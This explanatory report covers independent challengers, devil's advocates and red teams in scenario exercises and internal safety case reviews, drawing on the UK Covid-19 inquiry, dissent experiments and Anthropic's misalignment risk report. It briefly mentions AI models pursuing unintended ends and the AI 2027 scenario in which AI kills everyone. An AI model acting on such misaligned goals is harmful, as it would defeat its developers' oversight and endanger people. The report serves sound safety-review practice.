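# Independent challengers in scenario exercises and in-house safety case reviews

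## What a challenger does and what independence means

A challenger is a person or team that an organisation appoints to attack the premises of its own scenario, plan or safety argument. Governments, armed forces and companies use challengers under names such as devil's advocate, red team and stress-testing team. They usually do so because people who have worked on a plan together stop noticing what it depends on. A premise is any statement the group's conclusion depends on, whether or not anyone has written it down. Unwritten premises are harder to attack because the challenger has no text to refer to.

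### A pandemic plan and a company's safety argument

The UK government's risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 contained two scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, with 820,000 deaths in the 2019 version, and the other was a new disease other than influenza, with 200. In *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19 that she chairs, Hallett (2024) found that the second number was so small because the health department had based the scenario solely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Together, the two scenarios implied that only influenza could spread on the scale of a pandemic, which nobody had shown. The expert committee whose 2013 advice the planners used had called a new infectious disease "likely" but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19, which is not influenza,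 was over 225,000 by June 2023, far from the number in either scenario.

The influenza scenario also assumed that the illness and deaths would happen, so planners worked on coping with them and gave little thought to stopping the spread. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, called this a failure of "doctrine". Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, because he also saw sense in having a plan to use if every other measure fails.

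Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning unit, from 2016 to 2020, defended the planners by telling the inquiry that nobody can reasonably plan for everything. The system relied on adapting existing capabilities quickly, and her staff did not have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Hallett was not persuaded, and after SARS and MERS it is hard to see a larger coronavirus outbreak as unforeseeable. But any challenger should expect to hear an answer like Hammond's, because people often adopt a premise to save work and may know that it is a simplification.

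The other case comes from the AI developer Anthropic, which in October 2025 finalised a risk report (a developer's published assessment of its models' risks) on its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). The report concerned the risk of catastrophe from "misaligned" actions, roughly those in which the model pursues ends its developers did not intend. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument. The exercise was a pilot. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the level of capability at which its safety policy would depend on such a report, so the verdict mattered less than a later one would.

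According to an Anthropic speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, both reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the framing or details. The report's core team at Anthropic largely accepted the reviews without endorsing every concern, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

### The terms

The British planners were running a scenario exercise, and Anthropic was making a safety case. Six terms need keeping apart.

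| Term | What it is | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario exercise | A structured attempt to work out how the future could unfold, in writing or in a played game | Several futures can stand side by side, and nobody has to prove any of them |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | It has one conclusion, which somebody wants approved |
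| Premise | A statement the group's conclusion depends on, written down or not | It is the thing a challenger attacks |
| Devil's advocate | A challenger who argues against the group because the role was assigned | His or her own belief does not matter |
| Authentic dissenter | Someone who argues against the group out of real disagreement | The disagreement exists whether or not anyone asks for it |
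| Red team | A team that acts as opponent or critic of a plan, system or argument to find its weaknesses | The task defines it, and members may believe what they like |

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, lists testing policy and planning assumptions among the uses of scenarios. But scenarios bring assumptions of their own, as the pandemic case shows, so foresight practitioners have separate methods for challenging them. *Assumptions*, a guide from the foresight company Shaping Tomorrow, has analysts begin by listing the hypotheses behind their own analysis. *Assumptions* acknowledges that existing beliefs can cloud the list, which is one reason to bring in someone else.

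That somebody may be a devil's advocate. As Shaping Tomorrow's *Devil's advocate* sets out the job, the advocate builds the strongest possible objections from different starting points, or else examines the evidence and the process, noting anomalies, gaps and assumptions open to challenge. The group then strengthens its analysis or gives up the conclusion. The same guide names a weakness: the advocate may play the part without conviction, and groupthink may get worse if nobody takes the part seriously. An authentic dissenter has the conviction. The trouble is that an organisation cannot produce one to order, and it may not like the one it has. (Psychologists have compared the two in experiments.)

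Definitions of red teaming differ on whether the team must be separate from the people it criticises, although the name suggests it must. Hallett defines red teams as groups external to the structures that advise and decide, and cites the Ministry of Defence's own handbook for this. Yet the third edition of that handbook, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), moves away in its preface from independent red teams and towards a "red team mindset". A short notice of the handbook, Wired-Gov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), likewise defines red teaming as the "independent application" of critical thinking techniques. On this view, independence is a quality of thinking, which a planner could presumably apply to her own plan. Doing so may well improve the plan, but it doesn't change who pays her or who decides on her promotion.

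The reviewed organisation is the one whose scenario or safety case is being challenged. An inside reviewer works for that organisation, and an outside reviewer does not. Among people who challenge safety cases, a defeater is a doubt or counter-example that, if it stands, breaks a step in the argument. A counter-case is a full argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

### Four kinds of independence

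The Anthropic speaker used "independent" in two senses, calling the stress-testing staff "an independent team at Anthropic" and METR an "independent nonprofit with no financial relationship". For the stress-testing team, it means that people other than the authors did their own analysis with the same information. For METR, it mostly means the lack of a financial relationship. "Independence" can refer to at least four separate properties, and a challenger can have any one of them without the others.

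Independence of belief means that the challenger does not already hold the group's view. An engineer on a product team who thinks the team's safety case is wrong has this kind of independence, but she may have no other. She may have trained alongside the people who wrote the safety case, use their methods, report to the head of the project, and have a bonus that depends on the launch.

A biologist who joins the same team from a university has independence of error, meaning he does not share the group's blind spots. He may catch mistakes that no software engineer would, even though he likes the product, expects the same bonus and answers to the same manager. People easily confuse this with independence of belief, but the biologist can notice that a test is faulty even if he accepts the conclusion. The engineer can reject the conclusion and still trust that test, as everyone else does.

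Independence of interest means neither gaining nor losing from the verdict. An employee in a protected post has it if her salary and job are safe whatever she writes. But she is still unlikely to reach an unwelcome finding if she trained in the same school as the authors, already agrees with them, and may examine only what the project director sends her.

The remaining kind is independence of authority, which means not being subordinate to those who want the approval. An outside consultant has it because nobody at the client can order him to rewrite a paragraph. He has no other kind of independence if he depends on repeat business from that client, shares its outlook and learned his trade from the same handbooks. One could call the client's power to withhold next year's contract a form of authority, and it may have the same effect on what he writes. But it needs a different remedy, because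 changing whom he reports to would not make him less dependent on the client's business.

Real challengers tend to be independent in some ways and not in others. Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023), a government blog post, says the UK Defence Secretary's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gives him independent advice and tests strategies before the ministry carries them out. Its staff work for the ministry but advise the minister. That should give them some independence of authority from the officials who draft a strategy, and rather less from the minister if the strategy is his own idea. The British risk assessments also had "challenge groups". One of them, the Behavioural Science Expert Group, had a narrow remit and its members had little say in what they examined, which limits how useful a challenger's expertise can be.

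Independence of error is probably the easiest kind to lose without noticing. METR (2025) had an unredacted draft of the inside reviewers' critique when it reviewed the Claude Opus 4 report, and METR (2026) again received the inside draft when it reviewed the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Sharing the draft saves repeating work and shows an outsider where the insiders have doubts, but it could also steer the outsider towards the same questions. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that confidence grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. Agreement between two reviewers is weaker evidence if one has read the other's review first.

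The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own industry body, accepts internal as well as external assessors for open-ended assessment, where assessors choose their own methods. Internal assessors must be "sufficiently independent" of the teams that run the company's tests and safeguards. Hallett recommends that red teams for emergency planning come from outside government and the Civil Service, because outsiders bring a fresh perspective and lack the "fear of personal or professional repercussions" found among colleagues. The first reason mainly concerns belief and error, and the second concerns interest and authority. The Forum's condition can provide a fresh perspective, but it does little to remove the fear of repercussions, because an employee who is independent of the testing team still works for the company. Neither position rests on a comparison of inside with outside reviewers.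 Hallett relies on witnesses and published guidance, and the Forum relies on what its member firms do or are considering.

### Find, report, act

A challenge has an effect only if someone finds the flaw in a plan, someone then tells the people who decide, and those people then change the decision. One can estimate the chance that a challenge has an effect by assigning a probability to each step. A failure at any step leaves the plan unchanged, so a bad plan does not by itself show which step failed.

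Hallett faced this difficulty. She concluded that either nobody had thought about the gaps in pandemic planning, or nobody could get enough other people in the system to think and do something about them. She attributed this partly to groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Many witnesses agreed with her diagnosis, and two rejected it. The two possibilities call for different remedies, because the system needed people who think differently if nobody had noticed the gaps, but a cleverer challenger would have changed very little if somebody had noticed them and couldn't get others to act.

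Northern Ireland's Department of Health warned in its 2018/2019 risk register that inadequate planning might leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. The department did not do enough about this weakness because, according to evidence the inquiry heard, it lacked resources. By contrast, in a 2016 exercise simulating a severe influenza pandemic, Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, was asked to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country. He refused, and officials wrote new protocols for such decisions. Hallett credits his lack of expertise. His rank surely helped as well, because he could act on the problem he saw, and a challenger almost never can.

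Inside reviewers should be better at finding problems. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, whereas a reviewer who works from documents sees the intended design and may miss how the system runs in practice. Insiders also get to see more. In its February 2026 account of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had given its Stress-Testing team and technical employees generally access to the redacted parts of the text, and would give some external reviewers access too. But employment may make insiders less candid about what they find. Someone who has to work with or for the authors next year has a reason to soften a finding, and may do so without being asked. An outside reviewer may have fewer facts but more freedom to state what those facts imply.

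This is only a rough guide. Inside knowledge helps a challenger find a flaw in some detail of how a system runs, but it may not help them question a premise that everyone inside shares. British officials had planned for pandemic influenza for years and still did not identify the missing scenario. Outsiders are also not always better placed to report what they find. The Defence Secretary's challenge office has a reader at the top of the ministry, while an outsider's report can go unread.

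Changes at the last step are even harder to attribute. In January 2021 the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of its National Security Risk Assessment. The review recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, and the 2022 edition had more generic pandemic scenarios. By then Covid-19 had also shown the need for a range of scenarios, so it is unclear how much the review contributed to the change.

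Anyone who appoints a challenger, acts as one or judges whether a challenge was real faces two questions. The first is whether a challenger makes a scenario or safety case better than the group would have made it alone. The second is whether the challenge can stay independent in the ways that matter for finding and reporting flaws when the reviewed organisation employs the challenger.

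## Choosing between an assigned devil's advocate and a real dissenter

An organisation that wants a challenger can assign the role to one of its own people or look for someone who disagrees. John Stuart Mill considered both in *On Liberty* (1859). He praised the Roman Catholic Church for hearing a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint, and added that people could not be so sure even of Newton's physics if nobody had been free to question it. But he thought it was not enough for a student to hear opposing arguments from his own teachers, who would present them in their own way along with refutations. He said the student must hear them from people who believe them and will defend them as strongly as they can.

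Mill preferred a dissenter who believed the opposing view, but he thought a devil's advocate was better than no opponent. He wrote that when an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise. Most of the experiments fit this ranking, although they mainly test a different reason for it than the one Mill gave.

### What conviction could add

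Mill preferred real dissenters because someone who believes an objection usually knows its best version and works harder on it. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent in juries and businesses, gives a reason that would hold even if the believer and the devil's advocate used exactly the same words. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she said that you can't argue with a person who is pretending. On her account, a performance doesn't jolt listeners into rethinking the issue the way real disagreement does.

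Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, worries more about how the role affects the advocate. In "Against Devil's Advocacy" (2008), he objects to arguing for a conclusion that someone else has fixed in advance. People who do this get better at finding arguments for anything, which is a different skill from finding out what is true.

The advocate's fixed conclusion also limits what the group can learn. Suppose a sceptical engineer objects to 60% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones. When she objects, the odds that the plan is flawed triple. An advocate under orders to object does so every time, so his objection doesn't change the odds, and the group can learn only from the content of what he says.

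This is a good argument against treating an advocate's verdict as evidence, but a weaker one against having an advocate. If the advocate points out that the plan relies on a supplier that went bankrupt in March, anyone can check that, and his private opinion of the plan doesn't matter. Conviction should count for more when nobody can check the objection directly, such as a claim that a scenario is too unlikely to plan for.

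### The Church's advocate

The Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587, according to Nemeth's article *How to Make the Best Decisions* in Spirituality & Health. The advocate looked for everything negative about a candidate for sainthood and might argue, for instance, that all the reported miracles were fraudulent. He was one part of a process that could take decades or centuries.

In 1983 the Church streamlined the canonisation process and, in Nemeth's words, eliminated the traditional position. The title of Promoter of the Faith survives, but its holder now chairs the theologians who assess a case instead of arguing against the candidate. John Paul II, pope from 1978 to 2005, canonised 482 people, far more than any earlier pope of the twentieth century. That increase does not by itself show that the advocate had been holding back undeserving candidates.

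The numbers can't support that conclusion. The same reform simplified the rest of the procedure and required fewer miracles, and the pope wanted more saints from more parts of the world. Any of these could have raised the total without a change in the advocate's role. There is also no agreed way to tell whether a canonisation was a mistake, so even if losing the advocate caused the entire rise, it would still be unclear whether he had been stopping bad cases or only delaying good ones.

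The Catholic Church heard a real dissenter when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. It invited Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called her a fraud, to argue against her, and it decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his critique led to better scrutiny of the evidence. That is possible, but her only support for it is that the Church listened to him.

### Groupthink and the case for experiments

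The British pandemic inquiry partly blamed groupthink for the gaps in planning. Irving Janis, an American psychologist, popularized the term in 1972 with case studies of foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He thought members of a close-knit group could want agreement so much that they stopped examining alternatives. One of his remedies was to assign someone to play devil's advocate at meetings.

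Case studies like these are a poor guide to whether the remedy works. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) that much of the research on groupthink relies on ratings of dissent made after the event. A rater who believes that dissent helps may see more of it in the groups that did well. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time. That fits Janis's account of group members conforming, but it would also happen if first majorities were usually right. An experimenter can avoid both problems by deciding beforehand which groups will have dissent and using a task with a known answer.

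### An advocate compared with no challenger

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the best-known early comparison in 1986. Their groups worked on a business strategy problem using one of three methods. Consensus groups discussed the problem until they agreed. In devil's advocacy groups, some members criticised the plan the others had made. In dialectical inquiry groups, the critics also had to propose a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

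Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to go on working together. An organisation that chose a method by how people felt after the meeting would have picked consensus, which produced the worst recommendations and assumptions of the three.

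Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) tried to explain the result with new data in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*. They compared each group's work with the average quality of what its members produced individually. Groups that used either conflict method beat that average significantly, and consensus groups did not. The consensus groups therefore seem to have wasted much of what their members could contribute.

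Studies agree less on which of the two conflict methods works better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports that among 25 groups given a planning task, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 finding. However, the devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce their plans. Someone choosing between the methods could reasonably base the decision on the time available and whether anyone can construct a serious rival plan.

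Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk explain in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that the comparison was usually with an expert's advice, given without any conflict. Such advice is easy to improve on, but many organisations rely on it. The gain may be very small in forecasting. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes a study by Janet Sniezek in which a dialectical procedure cut the error by 1.3%.

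It isn't clear that the disagreement itself produced these gains. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that an assigned advocate also brings structure, because the group has to state its plan, hear a critique and respond. That structure might account for some of the benefit. If so, a loose invitation to "push back" may not work as well.

### An advocate compared with a real dissenter

Nemeth began her first experiment on devil's advocates in 1998 and published it in 2001. Her description appears in Spirituality & Health. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. The options rose in steps of $75,000, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from a pretest that participants would choose a low figure, and all of them started below $150,000.

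The messages each participant saw were pre-programmed. Two of her three supposed colleagues always agreed with her. The third agreed too in some groups, and in others argued for high compensation, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had assigned the role of devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments, word for word. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

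People who faced the apparently sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who faced the advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position. If that happens in real reviews, an advocate could leave a group more confident in a bad premise than before.

One obvious fix is to appoint someone who really holds the opposing view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer, while an accomplice typed scripted objections. In one version she was simply a dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she agreed with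 it. Participants then wrote as many solutions as they could.

Only the dissenter who had not been assigned the role of devil's advocate led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The three advocates did not differ on any measure, even though everyone knew that one was sincere and another was acting, and the sincere one used the dissenter's exact words. Being asked to play the part seems to have been enough to remove the benefit.

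This is a problem for any organisation that plans to appoint its best-known sceptic as devil's advocate. But the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Nemeth sometimes draws from it. Because the scripts were identical, it could not test Mill's claim that believers find better arguments. The accomplice also couldn't depart from her script to answer particular replies, as an able advocate would. And the experiment measured the ideas people listed, not whether they could correctly decide if a plan was safe.

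### Real disagreement on a task with a right answer

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured decisions using a "hidden profile", a task in which each group member holds part of the information and each part is misleading on its own. The members can find the best option only by combining what they know.

Groups of three students had to hire an airline pilot from four candidates, A, B, C and D. Each candidate had ten attributes. C had seven good ones and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the experimenters gave each student only six attributes per candidate. Each student saw all three of C's bad attributes but only three of the good ones, and saw all four good attributes of each other candidate but only two of the bad ones. A sensible student would therefore normally start the discussion preferring A, B or D to C.

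The experimenters asked each student which candidate they preferred, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They told every group that one candidate was clearly best and that members held different information. Of the 135 groups in the analysis, the 19 that had received all the information all chose C, the best candidate, while the other 116 chose C far less often.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
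|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all of them were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one of them preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The middle row is surprising because nobody in those groups started with the right answer. Disagreement made them talk longer and bring up more of what they knew. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the information, against 15 minutes and 54% in groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members exchanged no information before choosing. They told each other whom they preferred and chose that candidate.

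However, the evidence that a mistaken dissenter helps comes from rather few groups. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had found C, the difference between 7% and 26% would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual level. The larger increase, to 62%, came from having someone who was right. That person had no more information than the others and couldn't prove the case alone, but kept the group talking about C. The experimenters couldn't assign this role entirely at random because they had to use students who preferred C, and those students may have been better judges or more persuasive.

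Earlier attempts had mixed results. In the 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus that started this line of research, 12% of the groups designed to disagree found the best option, compared with 24% of those designed to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the design did not work as planned. Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by giving group members different information, but at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the intended pattern of opinions.

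Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, used a modified version of the pilot task with 90 people in 30 groups. He found no general effect of disagreement on decision quality. Disagreement helped only among the ten groups that had received no special training, and that effect was significant only on a lenient test (one-tailed, at the 10% level). That comparison had five groups on each side, too few to confirm or refute the larger experiment.

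His results on training are more useful to someone running a review. Some groups did a jigsaw puzzle that illustrated how people neglect information that only one member has, or how they cling to their first choice, and then heard an explanation. The trained groups mentioned more information but did not make better decisions. Better decisions were associated with how members weighed information that was new to them or contradicted their first choice. A long, wide-ranging meeting therefore does not prove that a challenge has worked.

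### Using both

Disagreement and an assigned advocate may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. People first stated how they would divide money between two alternatives. The experimenters then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed, and in some groups they made one member the devil's advocate.

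Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. One plausible explanation is that the procedure made the group hear disagreement that already existed. If so, the advocate's role may be most valuable when it guarantees people who already disagree a place on the agenda.

### Why the studies seem to conflict

Schwenk's findings support appointing a devil's advocate, but Nemeth's do not. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what their experiments compared and how they measured success.

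| Experiment | Comparison | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Advocate or dialectical inquiry against consensus | Quality of recommendations and assumptions |
| Nemeth's compensation case | Advocate against apparent dissenter and no dissent | Number and balance of thoughts |
| Nemeth and colleagues, management problem | Three kinds of advocate against apparent dissenter | Number and quality of solutions |
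| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Real disagreement against agreement | Choosing the right candidate |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Advocate, real disagreement, or both | Less persistence with a losing course |

An advocate can be better than no challenge and still worse than a dissenter, but the findings disagree on one point. Nemeth found that advocates made people defend their first opinion, which one would expect to make decisions worse. Yet in the strategy experiments, groups with advocates made better decisions than groups that used consensus. Perhaps the critics in the strategy groups helped because they could read the plan and criticize its weak points, while Nemeth's accomplice had to keep to a script. Or perhaps people can think more defensively and still fix the flaws they are shown. No experiment described here distinguishes between these explanations.

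### From student groups to professional reviews

Most of these participants were students who had known about the problem for less than an hour, but some evidence comes from working people. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which final-year business students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than either devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants liked it best, contrary to the earlier finding that people prefer consensus. In another experiment, with 201 employees and managers, real differences of opinion did more than an assigned advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. The advantage of real dissent is therefore probably not limited to students.

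Its size in a professional review is much harder to guess. The pilot task resembles a safety review in one respect, because specialists in a review also hold different pieces of the evidence, and a summary for the whole team may leave out the decisive one. But the students knew that a right answer existed and that the group had everything it needed to find it, whereas reviewers of a scenario or a safety case usually don't know either of these things.

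The students also had less time to become committed to a view. They had spent 25 minutes with their information sheets, while a team may have worked on a safety case for months. Klocke suggests that disagreement can lead strongly convinced people to select information that supports their own side, and the groups that disagreed in his experiment did share information in this one-sided way. He also cites field studies in which dissent improved decisions only when the members trusted one another.

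The experiments also leave out the most difficult part of dissent inside an organisation, which is speaking up. A student who prefers another pilot loses nothing by saying so, whereas members of real decision-making groups often withhold a divergent view, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. A real dissenter who stays silent is less useful than an assigned advocate who speaks. Of the three steps of finding, reporting and acting on a flaw, the experiments provide a fair amount of evidence about the first and some about the last, but they make reporting artificially easy.

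### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can produce objections on request and has no career that objecting could harm. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested one as a devil's advocate in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions using recommendations from an AI system, while the language model argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on the AI system.

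That experiment did not compare the model with a human dissenter. If Nemeth is right about conviction, a model should have the same weakness as an assigned human advocate, because everyone knows it is objecting on instruction. It could still usefully raise objections that people can check, such as a missing case or a faulty calculation. It would be a poor choice if it had helped write the plan, because it might well repeat its own mistakes.

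### A rule for choosing

The evidence favours looking for a real dissenter before appointing an advocate. The dissenter should already doubt a premise the decision depends on and have information or experience the group lacks. A mistaken dissenter may also help, so the organisation doesn't have to establish first that the person is right. It should still prefer someone with a good chance of being right, because being right made the larger difference in the pilot task. It should ask for the dissenter's own view and avoid calling her the devil's advocate. A private poll before the first discussion is an easy way to find out whether the group already includes such a person.

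If nobody disagrees, or nobody who disagrees will say so, an assigned advocate is better than unchallenged consensus. The advocate should have several days, access to the evidence and a list of particular premises to attack. Nemeth told Schlitz that the investment firm Finchwood Capital does something similar. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm requires someone to spend days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then face questions about it. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, though that is her judgement and not an experimental result.

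Where opinions already differ and the organisation has a lot invested in one course, the escalation experiment is a reason to combine the two approaches by giving real dissenters a formal slot for criticism. Somebody should also pull the discussion together, because a group that only collects objections may not change its plan. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues ran 12 groups of four students in each of four conditions. They found that dissent helped groups distinguish more perspectives, while recapitulating the discussion step by step helped them combine these perspectives.

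### Signs of a performed challenge

Even a sincere dissenter can end up playing a role if colleagues treat him as the devil's advocate. In 1968 James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy at the State Department and the White House, described in *The Atlantic* how this happened to George Ball, the under secretary of state, when he began to voice doubts about the Vietnam War. Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate, and the label let everyone treat his warnings as routine. They asked him to speak from time to time, he could feel that he had fought for his view, and they could feel that they had given it a full hearing, while the escalation continued. Thomson allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet.

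Nobody has validated a test for whether a challenger's role is failing, but some signs follow from how it fails. One is that everybody can predict what the challenger will say and nobody tries to change her mind. People argue back at someone whose opinion could affect the outcome, so polite silence after a serious objection should worry the chair. Another is that the challenge comes after the announcement, or too late for anyone to redo the analysis, so the decision can't depend on it.

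The objections can also help identify a performed challenge, because they tend to stay general ("have we considered the risks?") and avoid the one or two premises whose failure would stop the project. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* similarly distinguishes dysfunctional advocates, who collect every reason why an idea can't work, from constructive ones, who help the team generate new options. Favoring the constructive kind is sensible in a brainstorming session but needs a limit in a safety review, because a challenger who has found a fatal flaw shouldn't have to propose a fix before anyone takes the flaw seriously.

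The written record is probably the easiest thing to check. It should show which premises the challenger attacked, what evidence would have settled each point, and who answered. A review that changed nothing may still have been genuine. An advocate who spends a week trying to refute a premise and fails has done her job, provided her notes show what she tried.

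## Attacking the premises of a scenario exercise

A group that writes several scenarios has usually thought much less about what they have in common than about how they differ, so a challenger should look first at what they share. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 about the arrival of superhuman AI, has two endings, and AI kills everyone in only one of them. Both endings depend on the same forecast of how soon AI can take over AI research, and adding a third ending would not test that forecast.

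### A failed premise and a worse scenario

People asked to challenge a set of scenarios often add a more pessimistic one. That can be useful, but it usually changes a quantity and keeps the premise. British planners could have doubled the 820,000 deaths in their influenza scenario and still have been planning only for influenza. If the organisation could meet the new scenario by doing more of what it already plans to do, the premise probably hasn't changed.

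MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers considered scenarios in which they could not depend on Enron for growth at all, rather than ones in which Enron merely grew more slowly, and they reduced their dependence. When Enron collapsed in 2001, the credit union survived. The managers did not need to predict the fraud or the bankruptcy, because the preparation was the same whatever the reason for losing Enron.

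A failed premise can also be good news. The delivery company UPS considered a scenario called "Brave New World", a deregulated and globalised market very unlike the one it worked in. The scenario helped persuade its managers to buy Mail Boxes Etc. and its 3,500 or more shops. Both success stories were picked after the event, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often it works.

### The procedure

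The order of the six steps below is based on reasoning about how challenges fail, because the experiments on dissent did not compare different orders. The best time for the challenger to arrive varies from step to step.

1. List the premises that all the scenarios share. The group writes down what must be true for each scenario to unfold and keeps whatever turns up in all of them. Shaping Tomorrow tells analysts to separate fixed elements, such as demographic shifts and resource limits, from uncertainties. Shared premises tend to sit among the fixed elements, because a group varies only what it thinks is uncertain. A challenger who joins early can object to the question the group has set itself, which may contain the biggest premise of all. But nobody can see what the scenarios share until several exist, so the list has to wait for a draft.

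2. Rank the premises by how much the conclusions depend on them. For each one, the group supposes that it is false and asks whether it would still recommend the same thing. Premises whose failure would reverse the recommendation go to the top, however safe they seem. Ranking by likelihood would push them to the bottom, because the group would hardly have built every scenario on something it doubted. This step favours a late arrival, since there must be conclusions to test. By then, though, the authors know which rankings would force them to rewrite, so the challenger should rank the premises too.

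3. Have the challenger write a separate list before seeing the group's. Someone who reads the group's list first will mostly add to it, and someone who has sat through months of meetings will have absorbed premises without noticing. That is a good reason to keep the challenger out of the early discussions. He or she needs the question, the evidence and the draft scenarios, but not the group's explanation of them. The premises that appear only on the challenger's list deserve the most attention.

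4. Build a scenario in which a high-ranked premise fails. It should explain how the failure could come about, what the first signs would be, and what the organisation would wish it had done. One or two such scenarios are enough if the ranking was good. The work can take weeks, so the challenger must arrive while there is still time and money to use the result. A challenger who starts too early may spend those weeks on a premise that the group was going to drop anyway.

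5. Require a written reply. The group accepts each objection and changes the scenarios, rejects it with a reason, or leaves it open and says what evidence would settle it. Shaping Tomorrow asks the devil's advocate what new information would change his or her mind, and the group should answer the same question. The reply comes late by nature, but it must come before the decision. A challenger who has worked beside the authors from the start may be too easily satisfied with it, so a newcomer may judge it better.

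6. Record what changed. Somebody keeps a dated copy of the scenarios from before the challenge and notes the reason for each later change. The record should start early even if the challenger comes late, because without the old version anyone can claim afterwards that the group was about to make the change itself.

A reasonable compromise on timing is to let the challenger comment on the question at the start, stay away while the group drafts, and return to comment on the draft before the group decides. An organisation with two challengers could use one at the start and the other for the draft.

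Many organisations would struggle with even the first step. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the climate scenarios that 24 major Australian companies had published. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios, what they had assumed, or how the results had influenced strategy. Without those details, an outside challenger can't attack a company's assumptions, and investors can't tell whether it chose the scenarios that suited it.

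### Shell's outside thinkers

The French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military were using scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took the method into business in the 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led the work at Shell, looked for what he called "remarkable people". Chermack and colleagues describe them as people who think outside the norm, frame situations differently, sense change and produce new insights, and whom others consider worth listening to. Wack and his successors brought them in to challenge Shell managers' expectations about the future.

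The practice is easier to document than its effect. Before the 1973 oil crisis, Wack's team showed Shell's managers scenarios with a sharp rise in the oil price, as he described in 1985. The team did not forecast the war and embargo that set off the crisis, and was not trying to. The popular story is that Shell predicted the crisis and overtook its rivals as a result, but this does not show that outside thinkers supplied the idea or that scenarios explain how Shell did afterwards. Some of the people who spread the story also had a stake in the method. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario work in the 1980s, went on to co-found a consultancy that sold scenario planning and kept its own network of remarkable people.

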